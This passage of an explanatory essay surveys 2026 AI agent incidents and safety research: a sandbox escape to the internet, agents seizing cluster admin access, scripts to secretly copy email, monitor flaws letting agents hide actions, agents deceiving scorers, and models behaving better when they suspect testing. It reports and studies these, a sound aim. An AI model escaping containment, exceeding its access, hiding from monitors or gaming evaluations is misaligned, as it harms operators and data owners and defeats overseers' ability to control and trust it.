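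Early results look good. In one experiment, agents became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But these are the company's own findings, and the experiments were preliminary. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so a better test of whether the improvement transfers is how well the monitor detects a different kind.

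### The September escape

On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, connected the pause with other incidents during the summer, when agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. The company told him that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

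The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

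This is the kind of deliberate testing that Morone and Woodhouse recommend, and it shows people learning faster than they had in the summer. But a more capable model might find weaknesses that these agents could not.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The fixes matter because much of OpenAI's response to the July breach depends on monitoring.

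### More incidents, or more searching?

OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

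OpenAI was looking harder for incidents, and some of those it found predate the new safeguards, so the longer list does not necessarily mean that agents are misbehaving more often. The September escape is better evidence about whether the lessons of July worked, because it happened afterwards. It supports the pessimists because another escape occurred, but OpenAI says it contained this one, which gives the optimists some support too.

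OpenAI disclosed another recent incident on 18 November. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads. If that is right, an attempt to correct one failure helped cause another. Yudkowsky's side would expect more cases like this.

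The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in the same month that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. The agents did gain full administrative access to one of the company's research clusters, which supports his claim. But OpenAI was able to stop the tests and quarantine the main model, so the breach gave people no experience with a system that could prevent them from stopping or quarantining it.

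Other developers can learn from such failures only if they find out what caused them. The AI security company Manifold Security collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports a median of 70 days from the first action to disclosure. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of cases, or about 14 of the 59. The count excludes incidents that companies kept to themselves, so it probably overstates how open they are.

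METR wants independent researchers to investigate causes as well as events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these researchers would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company training its next model during that time may get the answer too late to use it.

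### Tests that a model can recognize

Researchers have also tried to correct deceptive behaviour before it causes an incident. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They trained models to reason about written principles against deception before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

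The evidence for transfer here is weaker because some models suspected they were being tested. They wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and they behaved better when they thought so. In one experimental training run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

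A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations that it takes to be real and never in a test that it recognizes. If it recognizes a fraction r of its tests, the rate of misbehaviour that researchers measure is

10 × (1 − r) per cent

If r is 2 per cent, they measure 9.8 per cent, which is almost right. If r is 20.6 per cent, they measure about 7.9 per cent, which is too low but would still alarm them. If r is 95 per cent, they measure 0.5 per cent and might conclude that they have solved the problem, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

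So a rise to 20.6 per cent does not make tests worthless, but a continued rise eventually could. The rise supports Yudkowsky's argument that a safe test differs from the decisive attempt partly because it is safe. However, the result comes from one run, and one model's higher figure does not establish how later models will behave. The figure may also be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

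The agents in the Hugging Face breach put a lot of effort into reasoning about how OpenAI would score them, but they got it wrong. A model that knows it is being tested may therefore still misunderstand the test, which gives researchers some chance of catching it. Researchers should not count on this as models improve.

### Automated researchers

Christiano hopes that AI systems too weak to take over will help people align stronger ones. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported some support for this hope. They gave ten alignment failures to automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves), which mitigated all ten.

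If such results hold up, people could go through many more rounds of trial and error before a decisive attempt, and might be able to keep up with rapid progress in AI. But somebody had to identify the ten failures before the automated researchers could work on them. Yudkowsky is most worried about failures that nobody has identified, or that appear only in systems strong enough to take over. Mitigating a failure makes it less frequent or less harmful, which may not be enough when a single occurrence could be fatal.

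People would also have to trust the automated researchers' results. When the agents in the Hugging Face breach could not solve their tasks, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. An AI system assigned to make another system safe might do the same if it found deception easier than solving the problem, and people might not find out until they used the system it had declared safe.
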